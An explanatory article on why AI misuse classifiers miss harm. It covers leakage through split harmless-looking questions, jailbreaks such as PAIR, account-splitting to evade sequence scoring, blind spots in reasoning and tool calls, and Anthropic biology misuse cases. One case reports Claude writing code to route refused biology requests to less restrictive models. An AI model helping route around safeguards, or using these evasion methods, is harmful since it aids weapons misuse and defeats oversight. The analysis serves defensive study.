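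The second premise is rarely exactly true, because people phrase their requests differently and the phrasing may reveal a purpose. But a hostile user can copy the phrasing of a legitimate one, and some people involved in dangerous work have no hostile purpose to reveal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Such a researcher could describe the purpose of a request honestly and still be wrong.

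### Reading more than one exchange

The first premise is the one a developer can change. An exchange classifier that also reads the conversation so far, c, computes f(c, x, y), so it can give the same answer different scores for two users with different conversations. If a thief asks for a four-digit door code one digit at a time, this classifier can connect the requests when they are consecutive messages in one conversation, but not when the thief starts a new conversation for each digit.

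Widening the monitor's view moves the limit but doesn't remove it:

| What the monitor reads | What it can connect | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange | The request and the answer | Earlier messages |
| One conversation | All the messages in it | The user's other conversations |
| One account's history | Conversations over weeks or months | The same person's other accounts |
| All accounts at one company | Accounts that share payment or network details | Other companies' models, books, colleagues |

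For HaloGuard 2.0, Lenin and colleagues name scoring at the level of the conversation as future work.

### Information that leaks through safe answers

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, study attackers who ask questions that look harmless and infer a forbidden answer from the responses, without the model ever stating it. Glukhov and colleagues compare this with a problem in privacy research, where removing names from a dataset often failed to hide people because a combination of other details identified them.

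They measure the leak by how much the attacker's belief in the correct answer rises. If that belief is p₀ before the exchanges and p₁ after them, the leakage is

L = p₁ · ln(p₁ / p₀)

The logarithm measures the relative increase. Multiplying it by p₁ gives more weight to attackers who end up nearly certain. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the first has a leakage of 1.98 and the second only 0.02.

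A monitor can't simply add up the leakage from separate answers, as the door code example shows. A thief who knows nothing about the code gives the correct one a probability of 1 in 10,000.

| Digits learned | Belief in the correct code | Total leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1 | 9.21 |

A monitor that treats each answer as the thief's first would record 0.0023 four times, for a total of about 0.009, which is one-thousandth of the true figure.

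Glukhov and colleagues therefore require a limit on leakage that holds for every starting belief in a set. For the door code, the set should include the beliefs of a thief who already has three digits, to whom the last digit leaks 2.3. With a limit of 2.3 per answer, four answers can leak up to 9.2, which covers the true total. More generally, they prove that if no single answer can leak more than ε, k answers leak at most kε plus a term for how the answers depend on one another.

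They also describe a defence that would meet such a limit. The system gives its real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something harmless, such as a blank. To keep each answer's expected leakage below ε, it sets

t = ε / (the most that any single answer could leak)

Suppose a developer wants to keep the leakage over ten answers below 1, so ε is 0.1, and the most revealing answer would leak 2. Then t is 0.05, and wherever the defence applies, legitimate users as well as attackers get blanks 19 times out of 20 and lose 95% of the benefit. The defence is a proof of principle rather than a usable design, because nobody can calculate the worst possible leakage for a real chatbot. The limit also assumes that the developer knows how many answers one attacker has received.

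### What the leakage experiment measured

Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public benchmark used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They chose questions that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe and used it to filter the inputs and outputs of a large language model. They then used a smaller model to attack the large one, either by splitting each question into harmless-looking ones or with PAIR, an automated jailbreak that repeatedly rewrites its prompt.

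| Method and attacking model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided questions, Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Divided questions, Llama 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Jailbreak, Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 2.07 |
| Jailbreak, Llama 8B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.58 |

Dividing the questions leaked more information and triggered the guard less often. But on chemistry, the difference in leakage was statistically significant only for the Llama attacker. As a rough guide, if the attacker initially assigns the right option a 25% probability, a leakage of 0.48 raises it to about 58%.

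Picking the right option from a list is much easier than carrying out a procedure, so these results don't measure practical help with a weapon. The guard was also a general-purpose filter that judged each exchange separately. The experiment shows that such a filter can miss a leak spread over about six exchanges, but it doesn't show how well a monitor would do if it scored all six together.

Anthropic describes two cases of real misuse that also provide some evidence. In one, an Iranian user was building malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. In the other, weapons engineers in Yemen split the development of missile guidance software across sessions so that no session revealed the full purpose. The safeguards blocked many but not all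 of their requests.

### Scoring a sequence of requests

A monitor that reads a user's exchanges together can add up weak evidence. Suppose one account in 100,000 is hostile, and a hostile account is three times as likely as a legitimate one to send a certain kind of ambiguous request. After one such request, the probability that the account is hostile is about 0.003%. After ten, the odds are 3¹⁰ to 99,999, or a probability of about 37%. That is enough to justify having a person review the account, but not to ban it.

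The calculation treats the ten requests as independent evidence. A legitimate virologist may send all ten because they belong to one project, in which case the tenth adds almost no evidence beyond the first. A monitor that still multiplied the odds would direct investigators to specialists with long, consistent histories. If a hostile user sends each request from a different account, the probability for each account stays at 0.003%.

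The AgentHazard tests on computer misuse come closest to measuring sequence scoring. Guards did better in these tests when they read the steps together, but they still missed most of the harmful sequences.

### Why partial blocking may be enough

Sharma and colleagues have a reply to all this. Because a weapons programme needs many correct answers, a system that blocks only some of them could still prevent success. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is

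0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

This assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, and that the attacker has no other help. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of detailed answers at all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 60% at every step, independent | 0.6% |
| Half of attackers have a 95% chance at every step, the other half 25% | 30% |
| Five steps at 90%, five at 30% | 0.1% |
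| Six answers available elsewhere, four at 60% | 13% |
| Three independent tries at every step | 52% |

The result depends heavily on whether success at one step is independent of success at the others. In the second row, the average chance per step is still 60%, but a strategy that works at one step tends to work at the next. In the extreme case, a universal jailbreak works at every step.

Unequal difficulty across steps can help either the defender or the attacker. When the attacker needs every answer from the model, a few very hard steps make success less likely, as in the third row. But if textbooks cover the hard steps, the classifiers are blocking information the attacker doesn't need from the model.

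The 60% comes from the most successful participant in the human test, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. It is a share of questions, not a measured probability of success at each step. If the other four answers were always out of reach, the chance of getting all ten would be zero, while the chance of completing a process that needed only the six answered questions would be 100%. The participant had also submitted several reports, so the figure already includes some of the benefit of trying again.

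A missing detail doesn't necessarily make an attempt fail either. Sharma and colleagues' toy model allows for half-detailed answers. With ten steps instead of 50, it gives a 60% chance of success without classifiers and 7% with them, only an eightfold reduction.

Dividing a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones also makes each one more likely to be answered, but the attacker then needs more answers. If an attacker replaces ten forbidden questions with 60 harmless-looking ones and each has a 99% chance of being answered, the chance of getting all 60 answers is about 55%. Some participants in the human test did break tasks into innocuous parts, and none got half the detail on all ten questions. This approach requires knowing what to ask and how to combine the answers, and a non-expert lacks that expertise. In Glukhov and colleagues' experiment, a small language model chose the questions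 and combined the answers, but only for multiple-choice questions. The strength of Sharma and colleagues' reply therefore depends on how well an unguarded model could plan and assemble a real procedure, which neither study measured.

### Five cases from Anthropic's biology investigations

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes five research projects that could support biological weapons development. The company doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withholds the names of their institutions and countries.

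| Subject | What the classifier did | What Anthropic found about the wider activity |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked the exchanges about a grant application | A platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where Claude isn't available |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models | Weeks of planning on two weaker models |
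| How orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family, evade the immune system | Did not block it | A resold account with more than a dozen unrelated customers |
| A collection of venom peptides | Mostly let it through | A state-supported research programme |
| Computer redesign of toxins | Mostly let it through | A request to keep progress reports deliberately vague |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed work included gain-of-function research, which genetically alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. A classifier on its own would have done nothing beyond blocking the request. Anthropic's investigation identified the platform behind the request and found that the platform's developer had built a way to send a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

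The original block was correct and Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and the project continued. Claude later wrote much of the code for sending biology requests to less restrictive models, because the developer presented this as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit the chikungunya research, in documents that emphasised how the changes weakened the virus.

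In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says the researcher used these models because its classifiers block high-risk biology on the stronger ones. It estimates that the models gave limited help, mainly clerical support with data analysis and study design. If that estimate is right, the classifiers reduced the harm without stopping the work. But the estimate is Anthropic's own, and thousands of modest answers can save a researcher a lot of time.

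The classifier mostly let the venom and toxin projects through by design. It is meant to keep novices from making known weapons, whereas these researchers were working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in such work. It wants to offer its strongest biology capabilities only to users it has vetted.

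Account-level investigation showed who shared an account, which accounts used the same network, and where blocked requests went next, none of which appeared in any single exchange. But it can still miss things, because one person can open many accounts and one account can serve many people. The orthopoxvirus application, which a single customer wrote with Claude Opus 5 in about an hour, served many people through one account, so a monitor that scored the account's history as one sequence would have combined requests from strangers. The chikungunya platform also used a service that retains no data, which leaves investigators no past exchanges to review.

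A longer record doesn't necessarily reveal intent either. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, says that nobody announces a plan to build a weapon "in a comic book kind of way".

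Anthropic selected the five cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such work is or how much of it the company misses. Its count of 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026 doesn't show either of these things, because it covers every kind of violation.

### Traffic that no classifier scored

A classifier's error rates apply only to the traffic that passes through it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a large gap in coverage that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

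The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off blocking and logging, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledges that a hostile person could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent in this period:

| Transcripts flagged as high-risk | |
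|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate safety testing | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

The small remainder is reassuring about open requests for dangerous biology. It is weaker evidence about requests split across several questions, since a search of what people typed could miss someone whose questions each looked harmless. Anthropic also revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering the gap, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

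Other gaps are deliberate. Some outside organisations test unreleased Claude models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has asked all of these organisations to commit to a set of best practices. The reduced safeguards concern hacking rather than biology, but in both cases safety depends on controlling who has access.

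### Reasoning and actions

Even in monitored traffic, a classifier may score only part of what the guarded model produces. Many models write a long passage of reasoning before their final answer, but Lenin and colleagues trained HaloGuard 2.0 only on final answers. They point out that a model may write several hundred tokens of reasoning about a harmful request before declining it, and that this text is very different from their classifier's training data. The classifier might flag the reasoning behind a proper refusal, or miss a dangerous detail in it. If the product displays the reasoning, the user can read that detail even though the final answer is a refusal.

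A classifier of single responses can also miss tool calls, which are instructions a model sends to other software, for example to search the web, run a program or save a file. HaloGuard 2.0 doesn't cover tool calls, the resulting actions or retrieved documents unless their text appears in the response. If a user asks an AI agent to compile a technical document, and the agent saves it to a folder in ten steps and then replies "Done", HaloGuard 2.0 would score only the word "Done".
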